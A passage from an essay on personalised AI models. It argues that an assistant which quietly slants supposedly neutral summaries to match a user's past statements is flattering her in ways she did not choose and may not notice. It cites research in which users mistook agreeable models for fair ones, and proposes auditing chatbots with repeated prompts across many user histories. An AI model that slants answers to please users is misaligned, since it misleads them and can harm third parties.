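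One reply is that limiting automatic adaptation doesn't stop users from asking for one side of an argument. The farmer can request the best case against wind farms, knowing that the answer will be one-sided. But if the assistant slants a supposedly neutral summary because of something she said in March, she hasn't chosen the slant and may not notice it. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described agreeable models as "objective" or "fair", so they weren't knowingly choosing flattery over balance. Agreement can also harm people who had no say in the choice, such as a friend who never gets an apology.

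This reply justifies limits on hidden changes to factual answers, but not a ban on a viewpoint the user knowingly switches on. It also leaves companies with considerable power to decide what counts as a balanced answer. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could detect political steering by checking whether a chatbot's answers to the same prompts change over time. For personalised assistants, auditors would have to repeat those prompts with many different user histories, because an account with no history would show only the answers a new user gets.
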